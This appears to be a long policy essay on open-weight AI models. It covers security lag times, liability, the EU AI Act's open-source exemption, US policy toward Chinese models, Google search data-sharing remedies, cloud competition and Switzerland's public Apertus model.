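Published weights let independent researchers examine a model and repair its faults without the developer's permission. AISI staff need weights for some of their safety research. Published weights also give defenders a model that no supplier can take away. ITPro's *Big tech faces an adapt or die predicament* reports that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese-made model to stop a hack in an incident involving OpenAI.

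Fixing an open-weight model doesn't update the copies people have already downloaded. If a researcher in Nairobi fixes a dangerous fault, people who want the fault can keep using the old version. Outside inspection therefore does more to protect honest users from a model's mistakes than to protect the public from people who misuse it.

Keeping models closed has its own dangers. A few companies would decide who may use the strongest systems, and a break-in or a bad decision at one of them could affect everybody. The programmer antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading developer, during testing or through an employee's mistake, and closed weights would not prevent that.

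Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A software company can fix a flaw with an update, but he worries that someone could turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. I think he is right that the balance differs between fields, so evidence that open models help computer security can't show that they are safe in biology.

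### How much time a closed-first release buys

If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, defenders can use them to prepare before anyone can download a similar one. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate puts that period at six to seven months in cybersecurity. But much of this time goes on repairs. If *L* is the lag, *f* the time a company needs to fix a flaw and *u* the time its customers take to install the update, the time available for finding flaws is

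$$d = L - f - u$$

If a fix takes 90 days and installation another 60, a lag of 195 days leaves defenders 45 days to find a flaw and still protect everyone in time. A lag of 120 days, the low end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months, is too short even if they find the flaw on the first day.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, though finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it. Anthropic also decided who counted as a trusted defender, and supporters of open models worry about this kind of control over access.

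Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to an open-weight model about five months after Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's longer lag of six or seven months suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up. Z.ai published its weights around the end of August, and six or seven months before that was January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. However, the two comparisons measure different things, since Epoch AI combines several tests and Anthropic looked mainly at complete attacks.

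Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That is enough time to warn the makers of vulnerable software, but rarely enough for all their customers to install a fix.

AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released during most of 2025, so the time to prepare may be shrinking. Later attackers also need less money. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, each working attack cost roughly $1,000.

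### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

Most harm from AI will be more ordinary than a cyberattack. Suppose a developer publishes a general model under the MIT licence, and another company fine-tunes it on one insurer's policies and publishes the result. An inference provider hosts a compressed version, which an insurance start-up uses to answer customers' questions. A policyholder asks how long she has to report a water leak. The assistant answers 12 months, but her policy allows only 60 days. She misses the deadline and loses $30,000.

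Because the weights are public, an independent expert can ask the original model, the derivative and the compressed version the same question. If only the last two get it wrong, the adapter probably introduced the error. If only the compressed version gets it wrong, the host is at fault. With a closed model, the expert would need the developer's help, and the developer might have retired that version.

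Even if someone else caused the error, it makes sense for the start-up to compensate the policyholder and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The start-up chose the derivative, offered it to customers and could have tested it on real policies. If such a test costs $5,000 and the error would cost ten customers $30,000 each, even a 5 percent chance of the error justifies the test, because the expected loss is $15,000. The policyholder also has no practical way to identify the person who adapted the model, who may be a student with no money.

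The start-up may not recover much. The MIT licence disclaims liability, so the original developer and the adapter have promised it nothing. It could negotiate with the host, but a cheap hosting contract is unlikely to cover wrong answers. A firm that saves money with free weights should therefore budget for testing and insurance. Closed developers usually limit their liability too, but large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

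A developer that adapts a model should still correct errors in its version and warn users. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that these developers often test their models less rigorously than the original developers do. Neither developer can make every user install a correction, so a host that knows about an error also has to replace the model or tell its customers.

Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with, because a criminal who removes a model's safeguards and uses it for an attack is the deployer and won't pay for the damage. Making the original developer pay for every such attack could end the publication of capable models, but freeing it from all responsibility would give it little financial reason to test them. A sensible middle course is to hold developers responsible for what they could do before release, including testing how dangerous the model is without its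 safeguards. Hosts can monitor and ban customers, so they can reasonably have continuing duties that a developer can't perform.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places four main duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 excuses open-source developers from the first two. Open-source developers based outside the Union also don't have to appoint a representative there.

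To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that ban commercial use or set thresholds based on a user's size. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify, because large companies need a separate agreement for some uses. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence, meets the licence condition.

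Under the Act's introductory text, the exemption also excludes components offered for a price or otherwise monetised, but publishing a model in an open repository doesn't count as monetisation by itself.

The exemption disappears if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common approximation for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

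where *C* is the number of calculations, *N* the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* the number of training tokens. A developer that trains on 30 trillion tokens would cross the threshold at about 56 billion weights. It would then owe all four duties and would also have to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

Some of these duties suit closed models better. A developer can't monitor private copies for incidents, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once they are public. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues for rules designed specifically for open-weight models. Of these duties, evaluation before release suits open-weight models best, because the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

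The exemption doesn't cover every product that uses an exempt model. If the insurance start-up used GLM to set individual prices for health insurance, it would face the Act's rules for high-risk systems, just as it would with Claude. A firm that adapts a model generally takes on a model developer's duties for its changes only if its further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which very few small firms could afford.

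In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. In November 2025 it had proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", mainly to delay and simplify rules for high-risk systems. It didn't propose changing the open-source conditions in Article 53.

### How the definition of "open source" changes what developers release

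A legal exemption gives developers a reason to meet its definition. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, studied how strict the definition should be. In their model, a developer chooses its openness, *ω*, from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public and unrestricted). The regulator sets a threshold, *θ*, and a developer below it pays a compliance cost, *p*. An adapter then improves performance from *α*<sub>0</sub> to *α*<sub>1</sub>. The developer's payoff is

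$$\big(\epsilon\omega + \delta(1-\omega)\big)\alpha_1 - \alpha_0\omega - c\alpha_1(1-\omega) - p\,\mathbf{1}[\omega<\theta]$$

The first term is income, where *δ* is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model and *ε* is the value of a good reputation from an open one. The next two are the costs of preparing an open release and of running servers. The last term applies only below the threshold. The adapter's best choice is

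$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_0 + \frac{\omega\big(1-\delta(1-\omega)-c\omega\big)}{2}$$

so a more open model usually gets more improvement.

As an illustration, suppose *α*<sub>0</sub> is 1, *c* is 0.01, *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.5. In the full model, the two companies bargain over *δ*, but fixing it makes the effect of the definition easier to see.

| Threshold | Compliance cost | Developer's choice | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
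|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Closed | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Closed | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Opens to 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Closed | 0.19 | 0.50 |

With a compliance cost of 0.3, the developer opens its model under the lenient definition but not under the strict one. Under the strict definition, the developer pays the compliance cost and the adapter gains nothing, so the regulator makes the industry poorer without making it more open. In Xu and colleagues' openness trap, by contrast, the developer has to open its model and raises its fee.

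Qiu and colleagues find that some rules benefit both companies when the original model is weak, because the adapter's improvements add enough revenue for both. A strong model already earns a lot when closed, so opening it helps the adapter at the developer's expense. If the threshold and the compliance cost are both very high, the developer may withdraw the model.

If European law required open models to have public training data, as the Free Software Foundation does, developers that now publish only weights and basic documentation would lose the open-source exemption. Some might publish their data to keep it, but others would probably accept the extra paperwork and then have less reason to publish anything. The exemption also gives developers no reason to open models that pose systemic risk, because they have the same duties whether or not they open them.

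The theory treats openness as a single scale, although publishing a dataset and publishing weights help different people. It also leaves out safety and competition between developers. The numbers above therefore do not show where the legal threshold should be, but the warning about strict definitions is convincing.

### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor such models but not restrict them for now. In the chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the agency expected open weights to help companies that build applications but to have little effect on the market for advanced models. It also warned that open weights could make the industry look more competitive than it is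 while a few companies kept most of the computing power and talent.

The second expectation looks too pessimistic after DeepSeek and Kimi K3, though the warning about computing power has held up well. The NTIA also didn't foresee how much of the debate would be about China.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four restrictions that officials considered in 2025. The Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security officials considered an advisory discouraging companies from using those models. The White House considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four.

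The liability proposal would have given hosts a strong reason to be careful, but it would also have favoured the largest ones. Microsoft could insure itself against a breach or survive one, while many of the small hosts that keep prices down could not. Customers could still have downloaded the weights and run them without a host.

Pressure for restrictions returned in 2026. By June, a US government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After Kimi K3 appeared in July, officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The administration backed off after technology companies protested, according to New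 York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

The most public protest was a joint letter led by Nvidia's founder and signed by more than 200 organisations. It was dated 24 July and published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

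Many of the letter's signatories, such as Nvidia and the large cloud companies, make money from open models. Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which have produced or paid for much of the research on open models, also signed. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what disinterested experts think, though the signatories' interests don't make its argument wrong.

Accounts conflict on what the closed developers wanted. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI later signed the letter, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He supported tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against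 large-scale distillation, so both accounts could be true if the reports were about these narrower measures.

In August the Trump administration showed companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. It covers only closed models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they might extend it to open-weight models. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, though Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a shift towards narrower measures such as bans on government purchases.

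The excluded models are the ones that most need testing before release. Tech Brew suggests that officials saw little point in reviewing safeguards that users can remove, and wanted to encourage American companies to publish more models. But if users can remove the safeguards, that is a reason to test what the models can do without them.

Proposals for binding rules differ mainly in whether they act before or after a model's release. Mandatory testing before release, which Amodei supports for all sufficiently capable models, can apply equally to open and closed models. A power to suspend a model after release works only while someone controls access to it. A frontier-AI bill that relied on this power would therefore constrain closed developers but do little about copied weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has no exemption for open weights. It applies to models trained with more than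 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers in July 2026 of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The economic argument behind this charge is sound. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year, a developer with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance. Anthropic, which was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*), would spend less than 0.01 percent.

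Lawmakers can avoid most of this burden by applying the rules only to the most capable models. A university that fine-tunes a small model would then be exempt. For a developer that spends $100 million on training, a $5 million test would add 5 percent, which is a real cost but unlikely to decide whether it enters the market. Governments could also pay for the tests. A ban on Chinese models is different from a safety test. Amodei himself wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals from using the models.

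Even identical tests can favour closed developers. Suppose two companies build equally capable models that could both help with serious attacks. The closed developer can pass by adding filters and monitoring its customers. The open developer can't rely on either, so it may have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. The closed developer would then have that part of the market to itself.

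In that case the rule protects an incumbent because the open release is riskier, so the loss of competition may be acceptable. The same rule is much harder to justify for a model that drafts claim letters. Regulators can limit the harm to competition by testing for specific dangers, publishing the results and ending any delay once defenders have had time to act. An open-ended delay would do far more harm, since open models already trail closed ones by about four months in general ability, and another six months would more than double that gap.

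## Competition law, mandated data access and public investment

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up only its control over who may use that model. Google still has its click records, Amazon its data centres and Apple its phones. Governments can order a company to share data, regulate its contracts or pay for a public alternative, and each of these measures acts directly on one source of power.

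### Google's search data in the United States

In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the exclusive default, which gave it queries that its competitors never saw and reinforced its data advantage. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share data with rivals. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains the detailed terms, which he settled that December.

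Google must hand over a single copy of part of its search index, the catalogue of web pages that a search engine consults. According to FindLaw, this includes a list of the pages Google has crawled, when it added or updated them, and their spam scores. Google must also release, a limited number of times, data about users' behaviour, such as which results they click. Advertising data is excluded. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, Google must charge no more than its marginal cost, the extra expense of supplying the data.

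Recipients must be "qualified competitors", which means they must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete in or with the search markets. AI companies can qualify if answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a main function of their product. The court expects OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo to qualify easily.

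Recipients must requalify every year. The government called this unnecessary red tape, but Mehta wanted to catch any company that stopped competing but kept the data. The licence also forbids selling or passing on the data without permission from the court or a technical committee that helps enforce the order. Recipients may use the data to improve their algorithms, but only for search engines, search advertising or eligible AI products.

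Google must also supply competitors with ready-made search results and text ads for five years, because click data is useful only to a company that has a search engine to improve. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its queries, and the limit then falls. A small search engine could use Google's results for the rare queries it handles badly while it builds its own index.

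The Knight-Georgetown Institute worries that Mehta cut the government's data proposals so much that they may not work. It points out that Google's index seems to be at least ten times as large as the next one, and a single copy will go out of date as the web changes. Sharma (2026) argues in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that the remedies can succeed even if Google remains the market leader. That is possible if stronger rivals force Google to improve, but it makes success harder to measure, because Google's market share might hardly change.

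The evidence may take years to arrive. In May 2026 Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal because data sharing was "still months away", according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is set to receive access, according to Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026). The government has also appealed, and the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the government filed its latest brief on 21 October.

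### Europe's version

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places permanent duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, without requiring a court to find a violation first. Since March 2024, one of Google's duties has been to offer anonymised search data to other search engines. A company can formally comply with such a rule while supplying data that is nearly useless. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* attributes the very low uptake of Google's first offer to its privacy method, which removed between 90 and 100 percent of the unique queries, and to its terms, which excluded AI chatbots.

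On 16 July 2026 the Commission replaced Google's method with detailed instructions. Google must share the queries people type, their language and device type, the results they see, the position of each result and what they do next. It keeps its algorithms, users' account details and their search histories. The data will be at least a week old. Each recipient can have it for up to five years, a limit that should encourage recipients to build their own technology.

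Google has to protect privacy in three steps:

1. It removes names, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily connect two queries from the same person.
2. It deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as a street address or a password.
3. It makes details such as location less precise, until each user shares the same location, device type and language with at least 999 others. For 95 percent of users, the group has at least 29,000 people.

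The second step is the delicate one for competition because rare queries are the most useful to a small search engine, as Cliqz's experiment found, and also the most likely to identify somebody. Deleting by rare *terms* is a reasonable compromise. Few people may ever have typed "Can I claim for a leak under my neighbour's bath", but all its words are common, so the query is more likely to survive than it was under Google's method.

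Contracts address the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other records, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before receiving any data, another within six months, and one every year after that.

A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and two years of operation there. A company less than two years old can qualify if it has raised more than €50 million. Chatbots with search functions qualify, but their developers may not use the data to train general-purpose models. For example, OpenAI could use the data to help ChatGPT find a current web page, but not to train the next GPT.

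| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Court order after a violation | Permanent duty on a gatekeeper |
| Data | One copy of part of the index, and a limited number of releases of user data | Regular data on queries, rankings, views and clicks |
| AI companies | Eligible if their product answers questions on many topics | Eligible if their chatbot offers search |
| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |
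| Duration | Six-year judgment | Up to five years per recipient |
| Position in late 2026 | Both sides have appealed | Due to start in January 2027, but Google has appealed |

The European price could still keep small companies out because recipients share some of the set-up costs. If those costs came to €10 million and recipients split them equally, 20 companies would pay €500,000 each, but four would pay €2.5 million each.

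On 29 September 2026 Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. It also asked the court to suspend the order, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports. Google argues that the safeguards are inadequate and that users neither know about the sharing nor consented to it, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but the privacy problem is real, because the Commission itself relies on contracts to make the risk insignificant and contracts can't recover data once it has leaked.

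For the same reason, neither order adds anything to the data commons. Recipients in both places must keep the data to themselves, so a developer of open models couldn't publish it for others to train on. The orders might create a few stronger competitors to Google, including OpenAI, which is already one of the largest AI companies.

### Who gets the default position

A better search engine still needs people to try it. Mehta let Google keep paying to be the default, although its partners can now change their default every year and choose different defaults for different settings, such as private browsing. He feared that a complete ban on payments would hurt the phone makers and browser developers that depend on them. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the US Department of Justice argues that he should first have asked whether the remedy could work without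 a ban. The brief is one side's account, but it quotes Mehta's own warning that partners may stay with Google because it can pay more.

Payments for default placement may matter as much as data. If familiarity matters more than quality, as the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests, a competitor might gain more from becoming the default on a popular phone than from access to Google's click records.

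The Commission's second decision of 16 July concerns AI assistants on Android phones, which 60 percent of EU users have. Google's Gemini can respond to a spoken command and work inside other apps, while rival assistants have only restricted access. From July 2027, people will be able to wake another assistant by voice and have it book a taxi or suggest a reply in a chat, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google must give rivals this access free. It has appealed against this order as well, and argues that Android is already open to other services.

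The Android decision could help open models more than the search data will. A small company could build an assistant today on capable models with free weights, such as Qwen or GLM, but on most European phones the assistant couldn't do everything Gemini does. The access rule gives the company a fair chance to use its chosen model on those phones.

The DMA's record so far is modest. A University of Antwerp analysis from July 2026, as described by the marketing news site PPC Land, found that the law had moved about six million EU users to the Firefox browser but left Google with roughly 90 percent of searches. These results are consistent because Firefox usually comes with Google as its search engine.

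### Cloud companies and the AI developers they fund

A cloud company that invests in an AI developer often gets some of the money back, because the developer agrees to rent the investor's servers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of three such arrangements: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the investors received shares of revenue or profit, rights to be consulted on some decisions, and access to confidential technical or business information. They warned that the deals could make it harder for the developers to switch cloud companies and for other developers to get computing power. The study had no direct legal effect on the companies.

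Merger law has proved weak against partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control, so the deal didn't qualify for a merger investigation. It had also found that it couldn't review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic under merger rules, and the European Commission had reached a similar view of Microsoft and OpenAI. Merger laws are designed for takeovers, but a developer that buys most of its computing power from one investor can be legally independent and still have little bargaining power.

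Rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers directly address customers' dependence on them. In July 2025 the British competition authority concluded that competition in cloud services wasn't working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British customer spending, and fewer than 1 percent of customers changed supplier in a year. The authority recommended investigating whether the two companies should face special obligations. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether to designate them as gatekeepers for cloud services under the DMA.

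The EU also has the Data Act, which since September 2025 has required every cloud company to help customers move to a competitor. From 12 January 2027, companies may no longer charge for this, and the ban includes egress fees, which customers pay to transfer their data out. If the insurance start-up had 50 terabytes of documents and paid nine cents a gigabyte, leaving would cost $4,500 in fees. But if its software relied on features that only one cloud offers, rewriting it might cost $40,000, which the ban would not reduce. An open-weight model removes part of the rewriting cost, because the start-up can take the same model file to its new supplier.

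In his brief for CSET, Corrigan proposes that the United States ban egress fees and require cloud services to interoperate. He considers these measures more practical than helping new companies enter, because data centres are so expensive that the market might concentrate again. He also describes proposals to treat cloud companies like utilities, which would stop them from charging similar customers different prices.

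Corrigan's most far-reaching proposal is to separate the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft from their other businesses. The companies' own AI teams get computing power at cost while competitors pay full price, and cloud profits can cover losses on AI. Separation would end both advantages, but it would be the hardest measure to win in an American court. Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome because he found the link between owning the browser and Google's violation too weak, and nobody has yet proved an equivalent violation in cloud computing. Corrigan also notes that such cases can take so long that the harm becomes permanent.

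### Switzerland's public model

Governments can also fund new open models. Apertus, the Swiss public model that Mozilla mentions, is the clearest test of whether they can do so without a large technology company. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The team also published its training code, its methods and the means to reconstruct the training data.

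Most of the support came as computing time. The model trained on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the board that oversees the federal universities funds the wider research programme from 2025 to 2028. The larger version learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the usual approximation gives

$$C \approx 6 \times 70 \times 10^{9} \times 15 \times 10^{12} = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

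calculations, below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If each chip managed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the training would take about 4.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $9 million, without salaries, experiments or failed runs. A small country can afford that, though few start-ups could.

The Apertus team set unusually strict rules on data. If a website blocked AI crawlers in 2025, the team removed that site's pages even from copies of the web made years earlier, giving up the advantage that incumbents get from old copies. Training also skipped some tokens when scoring the model's predictions, which makes the model less likely to repeat long passages word for word. The data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and about 40 percent of it was not in English.

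In its developers' own tests, the larger version roughly matched Llama 3.1 70B on general knowledge and reasoning. Meta had released that model 14 months earlier, and the best open-weight models were already well ahead in mathematics and programming. This is a respectable result for a first attempt under those rules, and much better than anyone has achieved with openly licensed text alone. But a company that needs a strong coding agent has no reason to switch to it from Claude or Kimi.

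The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to Swiss businesses from its own data centres, and the non-profit Public AI provides access for people elsewhere. There is little public evidence of how much either group uses it. Apertus best suits a hospital or cantonal office that has to know what data its model was trained on, or that works in a language commercial developers neglect. Its training recipe may be more valuable than its weights, because another country can reuse the recipe with newer chips.

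### Who ends up with public money?

The EU is funding supercomputers rather than a particular model. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI Factories", which combine a public supercomputer with technical help and give start-ups and small companies free computing time. It also plans a few "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, funded partly with private money. A start-up could train a model at an AI Factory for free but would usually have to serve its customers from commercial servers afterwards, so the free computing time lowers the cost of entering the market more than the cost of staying in business.

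The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers access to government computers and to services that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia contribute. Corrigan contrasts this reliance on private clouds with proposals for a cloud that the government would own and run. Private companies could still use Amazon's cloud, just as they can use FedEx instead of the US Postal Service, but they would be freer to refuse bad terms.

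The design affects how much of the money reaches incumbents. Suppose a government gives start-ups €100 million in vouchers for commercial cloud services. The vouchers increase demand, so prices may rise. In a competitive market, the share of the subsidy that buyers keep is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon_s}{\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_d}$$

where *ε<sub>s</sub>* is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 percent, and *ε<sub>d</sub>* the percentage by which demand falls. Take *ε<sub>d</sub>* as 1. If chips are scarce and *ε<sub>s</sub>* is only 0.25, start-ups keep €20 million of the benefit and the suppliers get €80 million. If suppliers can expand easily and *ε<sub>s</sub>* is 4, the shares are reversed. A small national scheme would barely affect world prices, but many governments are now buying at once.

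Buying a public supercomputer also sends money to an incumbent, usually Nvidia. But the government then owns the machine for several years and decides who uses it, so a Swiss university doesn't need a cloud company's approval to train a model. Once start-ups have spent their cloud vouchers, nothing remains except perhaps software that works best on the supplier's cloud. Public spending is most likely to create a lasting alternative if it pays for things that stay in public hands, such as a trained team, a documented dataset or a machine that can use chips from more than one company.

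### Procurement and maintenance

Governments are also large customers, and Corrigan suggests using federal purchases and grants to give developers a financial reason to keep publishing models. The effect on concentration depends on what the contract requires. A ministry that asks only for "an open model" could sign a five-year deal with Microsoft to host one and end up as dependent as before. It would do better to require the right to move its fine-tuned weights, instructions and users' corrections to another host, and to test that move once a year.

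Restrictions on foreign models complicate government purchases of open models. A US agency that excludes Chinese developers would choose mostly among models from companies such as Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, so it could end up paying companies that a competition authority wants to restrain. The purchase might still be worthwhile if several hosting companies can compete for the contract, but it would do little to spread model development to new companies.

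Maintaining a model attracts less political attention than launching one, and models age quickly. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla's figures imply, a model that nobody improves for a year falls behind by a factor of 2<sup>12/5.5</sup>, or about 4.5. That lag would be acceptable for a while in a public model that translates official letters, but not in a coding agent. The software, datasets and documentation around a model also need people to repair faults and answer removal requests. A government that spent $10 million on a model could reserve another $500,000 a year to pay three engineers about $165,000 each. They would keep the model usable, but bringing it closer to the frontier would take another training run.

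### Open models or direct regulation?

An older American case suggests how the two approaches fit together. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor while AT&T had a telephone monopoly. To settle an antitrust suit in 1956, AT&T agreed to license all its existing patents, more than 7,800, without royalties and to stay out of other industries. Research by Watzinger and colleagues, cited by Corrigan, found that later innovation building on the patents rose by 15 percent in fields outside telecommunications, with small and medium-sized companies responsible for much of it. The research found no such increase within telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out.

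Open weights resemble those patents. They can do much to increase competition without other measures where the developer and its partners don't control access to customers, as in software for drafting insurance claims. In such markets, supporting open models is the better first choice because it doesn't require a long court case or make regulators decide what price is fair. A government that mainly wants cheaper AI for small firms could fund datasets and independent tests, buy from competing hosts and leave the rest of the market alone.

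Direct regulation is necessary where a company controls something that nobody can download, such as the default assistant on a phone or the records of a dominant search engine. It has a narrower effect than open-source releases and takes longer. Google has had to share search data in Europe since March 2024, but useful data is only due to start flowing nearly three years after that date. Badly designed rules can also protect the largest challengers from smaller ones. For example, OpenAI can afford an annual audit more easily than a new search engine can.

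The two approaches help each other most when customers can leave a platform but have no good alternative, or have one but can't use it. A right to switch clouds is more useful to a company whose model runs on any of them, and a free model is more useful on a phone that lets it do what Gemini can.
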